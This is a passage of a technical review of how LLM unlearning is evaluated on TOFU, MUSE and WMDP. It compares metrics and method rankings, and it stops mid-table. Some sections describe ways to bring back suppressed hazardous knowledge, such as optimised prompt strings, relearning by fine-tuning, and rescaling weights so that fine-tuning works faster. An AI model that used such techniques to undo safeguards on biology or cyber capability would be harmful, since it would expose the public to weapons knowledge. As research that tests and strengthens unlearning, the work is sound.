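A second disagreement is less convincing. After gradient ascent on 2 authors, the logarithm of forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, although the model still recited answers from the forget set word for word. When Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrased answers with the original ones, it dropped to −31.05. They take this as evidence that the metric gives false confidence. But −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, a clear failure by TOFU's standard. The numbers also need checking, because the forget set for 2 authors has only 40 questions. Even if the two models'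 truth ratios did not overlap at all, the p-value would be about $10^{-23}$, so −31.05 should be impossible. Whatever the exact p-values, the recited answers are good evidence that the model had not forgotten.

FADE needs a retrained model. It is also large both for a model that still knows the facts and for one that writes nonsense, so a rise doesn't mean that more knowledge remains. Cho and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes for every method, which may have suited some of them poorly. Chew and colleagues found that RMU clearly beat KL minimization at one shared learning rate but clearly lost to it at another.

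### When the test supplies the answers

A metric can also indicate knowledge that the model doesn't have. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU and hadn't been trained on facts about them, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Feng and colleagues conclude that facts about one invented author help a model guess facts about another. The model may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. Either way, a relearning test on TOFU can raise the forget score of a model that never learned the facts being tested.

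They make a similar argument about the strings that automated prompt search produces. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. Recording the correct answer letters for 55% of WMDP's biology questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers. This calculation proves little by itself, because the search used fewer than ten questions and had no direct access to the other answers.

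Their experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biology test itself, then used that copy and seven questions to search for a string. When they put the string in front of the test questions, the ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The ordinary model had unlearned nothing, so the rise can't be recovery from unlearning, though it may have come from better use of what the model already knew.

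The result also depends on how the evaluator reads the answer. With a string from the prompt search, accuracy on WMDP biology was 53.9% when the evaluator took the most probable of the four letters, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. In another test, Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest text that would make Zephyr-7B give the right answer. When scored by the most probable letter, RMU and NPO both made the right answer slightly harder to get. When the model had to write the answer, RMU made it harder to get in biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to make it easier than before unlearning.

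Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information a test may give the model, stating that limit, and reporting results for several answer formats. They also suggest testing for memorized text. If a model still reproduces a text from a prompt much shorter than the text, unlearning has failed, but if it doesn't, the result is inconclusive.

In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) look for metrics that wrongly indicate forgetting, using three data sets, one of which is about biological weapons. They generate text that becomes more probable under a model after a little training on the forget set, then alter it until it no longer resembles that set. After unlearning with NPO or RMU, seven metrics gave noticeably different results for the forget set and this related text in 61.1% of cases, usually showing less forgetting on the related text. This is a good reason to test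 beyond the forget set, but it doesn't prove the metrics wrong, because a method may have removed the original text and left the related knowledge in place.

### Checking a metric before relying on it

An evaluator who wants to use a metric on a new model or subject can check it as follows.

1. Train several models that know the material and several that don't, varying the wording and the random seed. Add at least one that knows only half of it, and check that its score falls in between. For hazardous knowledge, harmless technical papers published after the model's release can stand in for the dangerous ones. The evaluator trains some copies on them and writes questions in WMDP's style.

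2. Add models that should not pass: the target model behind a keyword filter, one trained to refuse, and one that gradient ascent has reduced to gibberish. If the metric can't tell these from a model that never saw the material, pair it with one that can.

3. Choose the cut-off on one set of facts and test it on another. Hold back one question format entirely, and remove any standard phrase that marks a question as belonging to the benchmark.

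4. Where retraining is possible, score at least three retrained models with different seeds. Their range shows how close an unlearned model can be expected to come. A score beyond the range on either side is a mismatch, including one that looks like better forgetting.

5. Run every stress test on the target model and a retrained model too, and report falls as well as rises. State how many training examples or prompt tokens the test used, and whether they contained any answers.

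6. Where no retrained model exists, as with WMDP, report what the metric recorded, for example "accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 64% to 31%", and don't call it forgetting unless written answers and recovery tests agree.

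## Whether a score on one benchmark predicts a score on another

There seems to be no published study that directly measures how closely scores on TOFU and WMDP correlate, so the evidence has to come from papers that report results for the same methods on both.

"Predicts" can mean that two benchmarks rank the same methods in the same order, that two metrics give similar results for the same unlearned model, or that a method that removes one kind of knowledge will also remove another. Developers usually want to know the last of these. The published numbers give little support for relying on any of them. In one paper, methods rank similarly on TOFU and MUSE's news articles, but their rankings on WMDP are less similar to either. Rankings on a single benchmark also change a lot with the model, the size of the forget set and the scoring formula.

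### Ranks on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Papers that test on all three benchmarks often use a different set of methods on each. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), which introduced SimNPO, adds "I don't know" training on TOFU, task vectors on MUSE and RMU on WMDP. Only SimNPO, NPO, gradient ascent and gradient difference appear on all three, and four methods are too few for a useful ranking.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same five older methods on TOFU, MUSE News and WMDP in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. One of them, WGA (weighted gradient ascent), gives less weight to tokens to which the model already assigns a low probability. The table shows how much each method removed, with its rank in brackets. The TOFU column gives the memorization score for forgetting 20 authors with Llama-3.1-8B, where higher means more forgetting. The MUSE column averages verbatim and knowledge memorization, and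 the WMDP column averages accuracy in biology and cybersecurity. Lower means more forgetting in both.

| Method | TOFU | MUSE News | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.57 (1) | 0.31 (1) | 28.5% (3=) |
| RMU | 0.55 (2) | 0.45 (3) | 28.0% (2) |
| Gradient difference | 0.45 (3) | 0.34 (2) | 27.5% (1) |
| WGA | 0.41 (4) | 0.47 (4) | 28.5% (3=) |
| SimNPO | 0.18 (5) | 0.53 (5) | 29.0% (5) |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of methods and checks whether both benchmarks put the pair in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order, $D$ are in opposite orders and there are $n$ methods, then

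$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. All values of $\tau$ in this section are calculated from published tables, and pairs with tied scores count towards neither $C$ nor $D$.

Five methods make ten pairs. TOFU and MUSE News rank nine of these pairs in the same order and differ only on RMU and gradient difference, so Kendall's $\tau$ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. TOFU and WMDP rank six pairs in the same order and three in opposite orders, with one tie, so $\tau$ is (6 − 3)/10 = 0.3. For MUSE News and WMDP, $\tau$ is 0.5.

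These figures are very uncertain. If the order on one benchmark were random, $\tau$ would reach at least 0.8 about 4% of the time and at least 0.4 about 24% of the time. The agreement between TOFU and MUSE News therefore suggests a relationship, but the figure for TOFU and WMDP is compatible with no relationship.

The WMDP ranking is especially fragile because all five methods have average scores between 27.5% and 29.0%. The standard error for a model that guesses is about 0.8 points, so a different set of questions could easily reorder the methods. The methods differ much more in how much they damage the model's general abilities, with MMLU scores from 43% for gradient difference to 55% for RMU. If we treat the amount of forgetting as equal and rank the methods on WMDP by their MMLU scores, $\tau$ between that order and TOFU's combined score for forgetting and utility is again only 0.3.

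The calculation leaves out the paper's own two methods, BS-T and BS-S, which suppress both the forgotten answer and the model's most likely alternatives to it. Both methods rank at or near the top on all three benchmarks, so including them raises $\tau$ for TOFU and WMDP from 0.3 to 0.62, but this increase is not evidence that the benchmarks agree on the other five methods. A new method often scores best on every benchmark in the paper that introduces it, so including it tends to inflate the correlation.

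### How well a benchmark agrees with itself

A correlation between benchmarks is hard to interpret without knowing how stable each ranking is. The next table therefore keeps the benchmark fixed and compares how methods rank by forgetting when something else changes. The comparisons between papers use WMDP and MUSE News results from *UnlearningSoup*, which has BS-T and four of the five older methods in common with Li, Wang and colleagues.

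| What changes | What stays the same | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU to MUSE News | Paper | 0.8 |
| TOFU to WMDP | Paper | 0.3 |
| 20 authors to 2 authors | TOFU, Llama-3.1-8B, paper | 0.2 |
| 1-billion to 3-billion-parameter model | TOFU, 20 authors, paper | 0.6 |
| Paper | MUSE News | 0.0 |
| Paper | WMDP | 0.9 |

Of the five methods, NPO removes the most when there are 20 authors to forget, but it ranks fourth when there are 2. In these results, a TOFU score for 20 authors predicts the MUSE News score better than it predicts the TOFU score for 2 authors. Agreement between TOFU and MUSE News also depends on the model. Their rankings match exactly with the 3-billion-parameter model, but $\tau$ between them is only 0.6 with the 1-billion-parameter model.

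The most worrying result is the zero for MUSE News. Both papers start from Llama-2-7B-chat, but after unlearning with WGA, one reports a verbatim score of 37 and a knowledge score of 57, while the other reports a root mean square of only 2.8 for the two scores. The first result means the model retains much of the material, and the second is far below a retrained model's score. Different tuning is the most likely reason. The agreement on WMDP is much better, but the two papers share authors and both build on the *OpenUnlearning* toolkit, so similar settings may explain part of it.

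Changing the model can alter how methods rank, even when each method has been tuned separately. Chew and colleagues ranked nine methods on two models that process images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The two rankings have a $\tau$ of 0.67. Gradient difference was first on one model and second on the other, but KL minimization fell from third to seventh.

### When the formula changes the winner

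*OpenUnlearning* has the most detailed published ranking on TOFU. The table scores all eight methods separately on memorization (higher means more forgetting), privacy and utility. The last two columns give the harmonic mean of all three scores, then of just memorization and utility.

| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
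| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

AltPO trains the model to prefer invented but plausible answers, and IdkDPO trains it to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer.

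The two rankings of the same eight models put 6 pairs in the same order and 19 in opposite orders, with 3 ties, so $\tau$ is −0.46. None of the changes of benchmark, model or paper described so far produced a negative value.

Gradient difference shows how this happens. Its harmonic mean is

$$\frac{3}{1/0.97 + 1/0.003 + 1/0.79} = 0.009$$

and nearly all of the denominator comes from the privacy score. A harmonic mean of three numbers can never exceed three times the smallest, so even perfect forgetting and utility could not have rescued this method. Without the privacy score, it comes first.

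The tuning also favours some methods over others. *OpenUnlearning* chose each method's settings by memorization and utility, because a real developer would not have the retrained model that the privacy score requires. For gradient difference, this selected a run that over-unlearned, and a gentler run might have had a much better privacy score. The ranking that includes privacy is therefore a realistic test of methods tuned for memorization and utility, but it does not show the best privacy score each method could achieve.

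Li, Wang and colleagues also tested gradient difference on Llama-3.2-1B with 20 authors to forget, but the method's memorization score was only 0.49, about half the 0.97 reported in *OpenUnlearning*. They varied only the weight on the retain set and kept the learning rate at the lowest value *OpenUnlearning* tried, while *OpenUnlearning* also tried rates up to five times higher.

*UnlearningSoup* combines scores in yet another way, using the root mean square. If $e$ is how well the model has forgotten and $r$ is how well it retains everything else, the combined score is

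$$\sqrt{\frac{e^2 + r^2}{2}}$$

A model with $e$ = 0 and $r$ = 0.74 has forgotten nothing, yet its root mean square score is 0.52. Its harmonic mean would be 0. The root mean square lets good utility make up for poor forgetting, so it is a poor choice if a developer needs both.

### Two metrics on the same model

*UnlearningSoup* also used a language model to rate the answers to TOFU's forget questions for fluency, relevance, hallucination and correctness. The next table compares these ratings with the combined statistical score for Llama-3.2-3B. Both appear to be on a scale from 0 to 10.

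| Method | Statistical score | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| BS-T | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| WGA | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| SatImp | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| LUNAR | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| SimNPO | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| NPO | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Gradient difference | 5.6 | 0.0 |

SatImp also gives different weights to different tokens, while LUNAR steers the model towards refusals. WGA ranks second by the statistical score and second to last by the judge's rating. Across all seven methods, $\tau$ between the two rankings is 0.24, but on Llama-3.1-8B it is 0.81. How well two metrics agree can therefore depend on the model.

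The two scores measure different things. WGA may have removed the facts and also ruined the model's answers to questions about those authors, in which case both scores would be right. An evaluator who cares about readable answers needs to score readability directly, since a ranking by statistical measures can't replace that score.

*UnlearningSoup* finds a strong correlation between extraction strength and its combined statistical score, and uses extraction strength as a quick substitute for that score during tuning. However, the combined score includes extraction strength on both the forget set and the retain set. Some of the correlation comes from this overlap, so it doesn't show that extraction strength predicts an independent measure such as the judge's rating.

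MUSE's measures also disagree when researchers tune each method thoroughly. *Forget What Comes Next* searched for settings at which a model forgets the news articles as well as the retrained model does. PINT matched the retrained model on verbatim reproduction while keeping 91% of the original utility, compared with 83% for gradient ascent and 68% for RMU. No method matched it on questions about the articles while keeping more than two thirds of the original utility.

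### Success with one kind of knowledge

RMU was made for WMDP but ranked second on TOFU in *OpenUnlearning*, which is some evidence that a method designed to remove hazardous knowledge can also remove private facts. However, its utility on TOFU was only 0.61, and four methods with better utility also removed more of the forget set.

RMU does worse on copyrighted text than on hazardous knowledge. In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiments, using it on WMDP lowered the model's MMLU score by only three points. On MUSE News, it kept 89% of the target model's utility but left a knowledge score of 51, well above the retrained model's 32. On MUSE Books, it removed nearly everything in the forget set, but utility fell from 69 to 0.8.

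SimNPO shows the opposite pattern. Of the five older methods, it removed the least on TOFU and MUSE News, but on MUSE Books its knowledge score was 30.1, almost identical to the retrained model's 30.3, and it kept 87% of the target model's utility. Even within MUSE, a score on one half is therefore a poor predictor of the score on the other, and someone evaluating the removal of a novel should give more weight to Books.

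Part of the reason may be how closely the text used for unlearning resembles the test. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) varied the format of that text. Gradient difference did best when the unlearning data and the test both used multiple-choice questions. RMU did better than gradient difference when the unlearning text covered the same subject as the test but not necessarily the same facts. The benchmarks differ in a similar way, since TOFU allows training on the test questions themselves, while WMDP supplies documents. A method that is good at suppressing particular answers may therefore score well on TOFU and poorly on WMDP.

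A shortcut that scores well on one benchmark can also fail on another. Merchant and Levy tried using trigram models for unlearning, which worked on MUSE but failed on TOFU. They suspect TOFU is harder because it uses instruction-tuned models, which are sensitive to further fine-tuning, and requires more complex answers.

*Forget What Comes Next* has the best evidence on methods tuned separately for each task. It compared seven methods on eight tests, trying about 2,400 settings. For each method and test, it found the best utility at each level of forgetting and computed the area under the resulting curve. The area is 1 if a method reaches the target level of forgetting without losing any utility. PINT averaged 0.95, compared with at most 0.90 for the other methods. It was the best or within 1% of the best on six of the eight tests.

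One of the eight tests is quite different from the usual benchmarks. Researchers had added random noise to some of a 2.7-billion-parameter model's pretraining text, and a statistical test can detect traces of that noise in the model. The unlearning methods had to remove the traces of 48 such passages. PINT made them undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, but the best of the other methods kept only 63%. A good average on familiar benchmarks would not have predicted such a large loss. PINT's result suggests that some methods work well across very different tests, although its developers ran the comparison.

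### Knowledge from fine-tuning and from pretraining

In TOFU and MUSE, the model learns the knowledge through fine-tuning before unlearning it, whereas WMDP tests the removal of knowledge from general training. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images and text, tests knowledge from the two sources separately for this reason. If fine-tuned knowledge is easier to remove, a good TOFU score would be weak evidence of a good WMDP score, even if both benchmarks tested the same kind of facts.

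*Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on text alone. It fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on invented people and things, and chose celebrities that the model already knew from pretraining. It then ran the same five unlearning methods on both groups, with the same number of questions for each target. The fine-tuned knowledge was more vulnerable to unlearning than the pretrained knowledge. However, the two groups also involved different kinds of facts. A celebrity appears in many documents and has links to many other people, so fame could explain some of the difference.

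Chew and colleagues matched pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge more closely, comparing real faces with synthetic ones and real landmarks with fictitious ones. When they applied NPO with the same settings to each, in both models the fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply in the first pass through the data, while the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. The models had to recognize pictures, so the size of the effect may differ for text.

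They also give a mathematical argument. A developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning, which leaves what the model knew at that point intact. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier version, and under the assumptions of their proof, forgetting a given amount of it always removes some other knowledge too. Restoring the earlier weights is of limited use, though, because it also deletes everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. In TOFU, that includes facts about the authors the model is supposed to remember.

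Relearning tests support the same conclusion for some methods. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and checked whether other facts came back. For random birthdays that a model had learned in fine-tuning, retraining recovered less than 35% of the lost knowledge when the unlearning method was gradient difference or training on random wrong answers. For RMU, the recovery rate was still high. The paper suggests that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but it tested only one data set learned through fine-tuning.

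These studies make it likely that TOFU and MUSE overstate how well methods will remove knowledge learned in pretraining. The studies don't show that the source of the knowledge changes how methods rank. If every method did equally worse on pretrained knowledge, TOFU could still identify the best one. RMU's high recovery rate on the birthdays hints that the source affects some methods more than others, but settling this would require comparing many methods on matched facts from both sources.

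### Other differences between the benchmarks

Benchmarks differ in several ways besides the source of the knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues used Llama-3 models for TOFU, Llama-2-7B-chat for MUSE and Zephyr-7B for WMDP, so any difference in rank could be due to the model. The relative size of the retain set also varies. It is about nine times as large as the forget set in TOFU when the task is to forget 20 authors, but only twice as large in MUSE News.

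Methods with the same name may also differ between benchmarks. *OpenUnlearning* notes that researchers had implemented NPO differently for TOFU and MUSE, and it now provides shared implementations.

Settings that work well for one combination of model and data rarely work well for another. *UnlearningSoup* needed up to seven rounds of tuning to find a good setting for one combination, then up to six more after changing either the model or the data. A method that scores poorly on a second benchmark may therefore just have the wrong settings for it. Giving every method the same setting doesn't make the comparison any fairer, because RMU and KL minimization swapped ranks at a different learning rate in Chew and colleagues' experiment.

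LUME (Ramakrishna et al., 2025) and the related competition SemEval-2025 Task 4 come closest to removing these differences. Both test whether a method can make the same model forget three kinds of material: invented stories, personal details of invented people, and biographies of real people. If a method removes the stories but not the personal details, a change of model can't be the reason. The stories stand in for copyrighted text and the personal details for private data, so these tests compare the two settings better than putting a MUSE score next to a TOFU score does.

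The results for the three kinds of material have to be kept separate, because the competition's overall ranking can't show whether the same methods led on all three. LUME also adds its material by fine-tuning, although the model may already have seen information about the real people in pretraining, and it includes no hazardous knowledge. Its results therefore can't show whether a score on LUME predicts a score on WMDP.

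### What a decisive experiment would need

A decisive experiment would train one small model on invented biographies, invented news articles and harmless technical documents in the style of WMDP's, with the same number of facts in each. Researchers would mix half of each kind into pretraining and add the other half by fine-tuning. The random-noise test shows that researchers can plant test material in the pretraining of a model with 2.7 billion parameters. They would also keep a set of matched documents out of training to measure how well the model can guess facts it wasn't trained on.

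The design separates two possible reasons for a poor correlation between TOFU and WMDP: the source of the knowledge (fine-tuning or pretraining) and its kind (biographies or technical documents). If methods rank alike on both kinds when the source is the same, but differently when the sources differ, the source is what matters. If they rank differently even when the source is the same, the kind of knowledge matters.

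Everything else would have to stay fixed:

- Each fact needs the same set of probes, such as multiple choice, direct questions and text to continue. Otherwise a difference between biographies and technical facts could come from the form of the question.
- The text available for unlearning should resemble the test questions equally closely for every kind of material, since this seems to affect RMU and gradient difference differently.
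- The scores must have the same target. TOFU and MUSE compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, whereas *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) describes WMDP as a test of suppressed capability. The experiment should report both kinds of score for all the material.
- Every method should have the same tuning budget for each kind of material, and the researchers should choose the rule for picking the best run in advance.
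- The order of training should be the same, or vary on purpose. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) has a suitable design. It puts each base model through the same four stages of training in four different orders, one stage being TOFU's facts, before running an identical unlearning step.

The experiment would also need many more methods. With five, a two-sided test at the 5% level is significant only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exactly reversed. With 20, a $\tau$ of about 0.32 would be significant, though variants of the same method should not count as separate methods. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how closely rankings for the same kind of knowledge agree, and one could not reasonably expect rankings for two different kinds to agree more closely than that.

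## Which privacy and copyright metrics hazardous-knowledge evaluators use

Researchers who test a method on several benchmarks usually use different metrics for each. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* chooses its settings on TOFU by forget quality and lost utility, but scores WMDP by accuracy and MMLU. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports verbatim and knowledge memorization on MUSE, but only accuracy on WMDP. Both papers follow each benchmark's usual protocol, so leaving out a metric doesn't mean they rejected it.

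In the table, "left out" means that papers on hazardous knowledge generally don't report a metric, whether or not it would suit them.

| Metric | In work on hazardous knowledge | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | Left out | WMDP has no retrained model |
| Truth ratio | Left out, but a close relative is in use | WMDP normally scores letters, not answer texts |
| PrivLeak and other membership tests | Left out | No exact list of training texts |
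| Verbatim overlap | One group argues against it | The same dangerous knowledge fits many wordings |
| Extraction strength | Left out | It counts only exact wording |
| Knowledge questions | Used, mostly as multiple choice | Easy to score |
| Utility | Used, with different questions | The developer has to choose what to protect |
| Successive requests | Rarely tested | Developers usually remove a subject all at once |

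### Forget quality, the truth ratio and membership tests

Forget quality compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, so nobody can compute it on WMDP as it stands.

The truth ratio needs only right and wrong answers, and WMDP supplies both. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, come close to using it. They made a version of WMDP's biology test with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. Instead, they measure the perplexity of each answer separately, corrected for length:

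$$\text{PPL}(a) = P(a \mid q)^{-1/|a|}$$

Perplexity is the inverse of TOFU's length-adjusted probability, so the answer with the lowest perplexity has the highest adjusted probability. Suppose the right answer has an adjusted probability of 0.20 and the wrong ones have 0.22, 0.05 and 0.06. The model gets the question wrong, but the truth ratio is 0.11/0.20 = 0.55, so the right answer is almost twice as likely as the average wrong one. Evaluators who already compute these probabilities could report the ratio without running the model again.

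Membership tests are a poor fit for a different reason. PrivLeak needs texts that were definitely in the training data, and nobody has a list of such texts for WMDP. *ICCU* notes that the knowledge WMDP covers overlaps substantially with ordinary pretraining data. Even a perfect membership test would not show whether a model retains hazardous knowledge, because a model can explain how to enhance a virus even when no test can link the model to any particular virology paper.

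### Overlap, entailment and extraction strength

Reisizadeh and colleagues gave the clearest rejection when choosing how to score answers in their Leak@k tests. For WMDP, they judged ROUGE-L, cosine similarity and the entailment score less suitable because the answers are open-ended and specialized and often involve reasoning that word overlap can't capture. They used both multiple-choice accuracy and a language model as judge, because a model can pick the wrong letter and still reveal hazardous knowledge in its explanation.

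The hazardous-knowledge evaluators chose metrics based more on the form of the answers than on the kind of knowledge. On MUSE, they kept ROUGE-L recall because the correct answers are a few keywords. On TOFU, they preferred entailment and a judge because the correct answers are full sentences in which only a few words are sensitive. They therefore argue against using ROUGE-L for TOFU's private facts as well.

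Their argument against using entailment on WMDP is weaker than the one against ROUGE-L, because an entailment model doesn't count shared words. Fan, Wang and colleagues scored written WMDP answers for entailment and got similar results from GPT-4o-mini.

Reisizadeh and colleagues abbreviate the entailment score as "ES", which other papers use for extraction strength. They don't discuss extraction strength, though a reader could easily mistake their remark about "ES" for a rejection of it.

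Most WMDP results don't include extraction strength, which counts only exact completions. Someone who wants a laboratory method doesn't need the original sentences. The metric would make more sense for hazards that consist of an exact string, such as exploit code or a genetic sequence.

### Knowledge questions, utility and successive requests

Knowledge questions are the main thing the two kinds of benchmark have in common, but some of WMDP's multiple-choice questions can be answered without the knowledge they test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions. A model could score far above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any virology, and the usual correction for guessing would still count the excess as knowledge. They removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which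 left 868 questions. An evaluator who wants to measure knowledge should prefer this smaller set, or at least report results on it too.

*EvoMU* even trains on WMDP's biology questions themselves, so its scores are weak evidence that the model has lost the rest of the field.

Hazardous-knowledge evaluators also test utility, but with different questions. TOFU measures model utility partly by asking about the invented authors that the model was not meant to forget. WMDP has no equivalent, so most papers use MMLU instead. The harmless boundary questions of Diamant and colleagues are a stricter test. RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions in that set from 96% to 46%.

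Papers also use different parts of MMLU. O'Brien and colleagues report school and college biology separately from 53 subjects outside biology, and leave out virology because it overlaps with WMDP. Wang and colleagues say their MMLU score focuses on subjects similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which may partly explain why RMU seemed to do much more damage in their experiments than in the 2024 paper.

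The form of the data also determines which methods appear in a comparison. Wang and colleagues left "I don't know" training and several other methods out of their WMDP tests because those methods need questions and answers to train on, and WMDP supplies plain documents. A method can therefore rank first on TOFU without having a WMDP score.

Successive requests remain rare in this work, with *ICCU*'s sequence of three subjects as an exception.

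### Whether WMDP tests unlearning at all

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that much of this work needs another name. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of precisely specified training data. If $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the retrained model and $\mathcal{L}$ the probability distribution over the models that a procedure can produce, approximate unlearning requires

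$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where Dist is some measure of difference and $\tau$ is a tolerance. They accept many choices of Dist, including comparisons of behaviour, as long as the baseline is retraining. TOFU's forget quality is an attempt at such a comparison. WMDP's accuracy involves no $\Theta_R$, so they conclude that it measures suppressed capability and not equivalence to retraining.

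One argument distinguishes unlearning requests by how they determine what the model should lose. A deletion request specifies the data to remove, and the model may keep whatever a model retrained without that data would know. For a request to forget bomb-making, the developer has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well. Success then means complying with the developer's policy, and another developer could reasonably choose a different one.

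Some critics think that using "unlearning" to mean both removing the influence of data and suppressing outputs leads researchers to misuse metrics. Several later papers use TOFU without its retrained model and count any failure to reproduce the answer as success. MUSE includes a retrained model but treats lower scores for verbatim and knowledge memorization as better. This criticism therefore applies to privacy and copyright work too.

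Some method papers already describe WMDP in similar terms. *EvoMU* and *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) both call it a test of capability suppression. The second paper's method lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting activations while the model runs. That is an excellent WMDP score, but the method deleted nothing because it leaves the weights unchanged. However, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a security-focused survey, still ranks equivalence to retraining highest among its three levels of forgetting.

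A safety evaluator can reply that if nobody can get the instructions out of the model, it makes little difference whether the model resembles a retrained one. Yoon, Jun and No agree that suppressing the material is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs, but they object that it may return when someone rewords the question or fine-tunes the model.

The safety evaluator's reply seems right for a model that people can use only through a chat window, provided the tests include determined attempts to get around the suppression. If the weights are public, users can also obtain whatever further training brings back.

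But a model could match a retrained model's outputs almost exactly and still hold the unwanted capability in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's outputs on both languages until the difference was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the reference model learned it. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model.

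Even a model that never learned the material can help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without hazardous biology could answer questions about it when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Equivalence to a model retrained without the data is the right standard for a claim that the data has been deleted, but a safety claim needs other evidence.

Yoon, Jun and No would accept labels such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if researchers tied each to its own baseline. Using such labels is probably more realistic than persuading the field to give up the word "unlearning".

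### Filtered models as a reference

Yoon, Jun and No recommend that evaluators who cannot retrain a model use an explicit substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or a checkpoint from before the data entered training. For hazardous knowledge, the closest substitute is a model pretrained on filtered data.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used a language model to extract key terms from WMDP's 24,453 biology documents. Their strong filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. They released the filtered models and an unfiltered one, and suggest using them to test unlearning methods. An evaluator could apply a method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered ones.

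*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) shows that comparing an unlearned model with one that never learned the data can reveal over-unlearning that a test of accuracy alone would miss. The study used two small models and invented people with one fact each, a city of birth. Both GPT-2 after unlearning with NPO and a model that had never learned about these people rarely named the right city. But the never-taught model gave the right city an average log-probability of −9, or about 1 in 8,000, while the NPO models gave it −33 and −36, or less than 1 in 100 trillion. Part of the drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probabilities for people whom no model had learned about, but the rest was specific to the forgotten people.

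Using a filtered model as the reference can also change how a WMDP score is interpreted. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which changes a trained model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does. Circuit breaking scored slightly lower than filtering on their 868 multiple-choice questions. That is the better result by WMDP's rule, but if the filtered model is the reference, circuit breaking may have removed too much. Filtering scored slightly lower on the questions without visible options, so the conclusion also depends on the question format.

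Filtered models are only a rough substitute for a retrained model. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, so their models also lack some harmless biology. The key terms came from WMDP's documents, which makes the models a better reference for WMDP than for other hazards. The unfiltered model reached only about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so it is a weak stand-in for a leading model.

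The choice of filter also affects how much loss of neighbouring knowledge looks normal. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trained models on Wikipedia with two filters. One removed only the biology articles, while the other also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. A method that damages a model's knowledge of medicine would look bad beside the first model and acceptable beside the second. Evaluators could measure how far two filtered models differ from each other before judging an unlearned one. Otherwise TOFU's statistical test would be too strict, since with 1,076 questions it fails any model whose largest gap from the reference exceeds about 0.06.

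Researchers also dispute whether filtered models resist relearning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and found them far more resistant than models with safeguards added after training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, attribute this resistance to how the weights happen to be scaled. In each attention layer, they multiplied one set of weights by a constant and divided a matching set by it. The two changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers, but fine-tuning changes it at a different speed. They tested this with 293 training steps on WMDP's biology test and reported accuracy on the training questions and on held-out ones.

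| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
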